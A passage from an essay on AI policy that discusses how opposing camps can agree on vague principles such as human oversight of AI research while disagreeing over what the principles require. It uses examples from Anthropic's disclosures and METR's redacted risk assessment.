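This is close to an incompletely theorized agreement, and it goes further than the joint article because it would restrict development. Narayanan would give up little by accepting it, since he sees human bottlenecks as both likely and desirable. An accelerationist like Anish Acharya, who doubts that true self-improvement is happening, might not give up much either. But an accelerationist who expects a closed loop to cure cancer within a few years would give up what they value most about AI.

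### Shared words, opposed meanings

People can sign the same policy statement and mean different things by it. Kaplan and Narayanan both want humans to oversee AI research, but a manager who reads a weekly summary written by an AI is, in some sense, overseeing that research. If a company counted that as enough, the two might find that they had never agreed on what oversight requires.

Stix and Maas take this objection seriously. They contrast a certification scheme that names its safety tests with a statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development". They think an agreement on vague principles would produce no policy and would also discourage people from discussing their differences. To avoid this, they propose tying agreements to concrete, actionable measures.

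This helps, but people can still disagree about a concrete measure once someone carries it out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power. Both camps had asked for such disclosure. Some readers took the chart of AI's share of the research as a sign of a coming intelligence explosion, while Narayanan thanked Anthropic for its openness but said the chart didn't imply one. He predicts that even if AI could do every well-defined research task, people would still be needed for the work between those tasks.

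METR's assessment of Anthropic shows a different problem. METR had unusual access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. A risk advocate might accept that reason, because publishing the details could speed up the race. Someone who wants outside researchers to check METR's conclusions would be much less happy. The joint article called for such information to reach the public quickly, but didn't say what to do when openness might accelerate AI.

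Vague wording can also help people agree. Sunstein notes that legislators have often been able to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", and leaving others to work out what that means. OpenAI's call for adequate safeguards could start as the same kind of agreement. But those legislators gave an agency the power to decide the details, and Altman and Brockman haven't said who would decide them for AI.

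Before signing, each side could take the simple precaution of writing down how the rule applies to a few awkward cases. For example, suppose a company's agents design and run AI experiments for a week, and a person reads only the final report. If Narayanan says this is allowed and Kaplan says it isn't, they can rewrite the rule before a company relies on it.
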